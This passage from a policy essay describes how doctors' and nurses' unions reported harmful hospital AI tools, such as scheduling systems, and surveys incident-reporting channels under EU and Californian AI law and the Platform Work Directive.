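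Once the program was running in November 2024, doctors sent the union screenshots and examples and filed incident reports. On 13 November the union's senior safety delegate took the slower legal route of demanding measures from the employer. The union reported the program to the healthcare and medicines regulators the same day, and its members spoke to newspapers and on live broadcasts. When the employer's answers were inadequate, the delegate went to the Work Environment Authority, whose inspectors came on 17 December and found several failings in how the hospital managed the work environment. The region had already paused the program by then.

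The union regards this as its own success. Because so many channels were in use at once, nobody can say which one led the region to act, though the order of events suggests it was not the inspectors. The delegate's request still mattered because it obliged the employer to answer in writing and gave the union a way to challenge an unsatisfactory answer. The doctors also used a law about their own working conditions to protect patients, which was possible only because the same program was harming both groups.

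American nurses without such a law have to look for other ways to report or stop harmful systems. Since 2023, HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital chain in the United States, has introduced a scheduling tool called Timpani at about 130 of its 190 locations. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), which summarises a Wired investigation, quotes Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse and union leader in Florida. She had asked for 50 particular shifts over four months, and the tool had given her different ones more than half the time. On some shifts, all four of her colleagues were junior, and she had to delay care for the sickest patients to guide them. Twenter's *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (2026) also reports complaints from several locations.

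HCA says nursing leaders make the final decisions. If so, the complaints should have been easy to resolve, and nurses would not be spending time appealing schedules and trading shifts. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with a fictional nurse, based on real accounts, who spends a week looking for anyone able to override the scheduling system. Wells and Park also found that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible for errors. In a 2024 National Nurses United survey, reported by Outsource Accelerator, 40 per cent of nurses whose hospitals used algorithms to predict patients' outcomes said they could not override a prediction they disagreed with. The true share may be lower, because dissatisfied nurses are more likely to answer a union's survey about a tool it opposes. But a person "in the loop" who cannot change the result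 cannot help at the fourth step.

### Who may report an AI incident

The new AI laws give workers' representatives little part in reporting. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must report serious incidents, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights, to the authorities. An employer that finds such an incident must inform the developer and the authorities. Anyone may complain to the authority about a breach of the Act, and EU whistleblower law protects employees who report one. A steward has no more standing in this process than any other member of the public. The whistleblower protection covers reports of breaches, so it helps less when a system is harmful but lawful.

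California's law on the largest AI models, in force since January 2026, requires their developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and lets the public report them too. Its whistleblower protection mainly covers the developers' employees who handle such risks, and does not cover a nurse whose hospital uses one of those models.

The EU's Platform Work Directive comes closest to giving workers' representatives a role, because they take part in each platform's regular evaluation of its systems. The staff who oversee automated decisions must have the authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, including bias that no single worker can see, the platform must act, if necessary by changing the system or ending its use. These rules cover all five steps for couriers and drivers.

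Elsewhere, reports tend to come out through lawsuits and the press. The Next Web's *Medical AI was meant to help* covers a lawsuit in which a former Mayo Clinic leader alleges that the clinic pushed an AI tool with a 67 per cent error rate past its own safeguards. It also reports that a dozen nurses at Montefiore hospital in New York, one with 39 years' experience, say the hospital replaced them with software in breach of a contract they had just gone on strike for.

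The Montefiore layoffs did reach the international AI incident monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD's entry, *New York Hospital Replaces Nurses with AI* (2026), records the union's complaint. But the monitor draws its entries from news coverage, so the same complaint from a steward would probably not appear there if no journalist had reported it.
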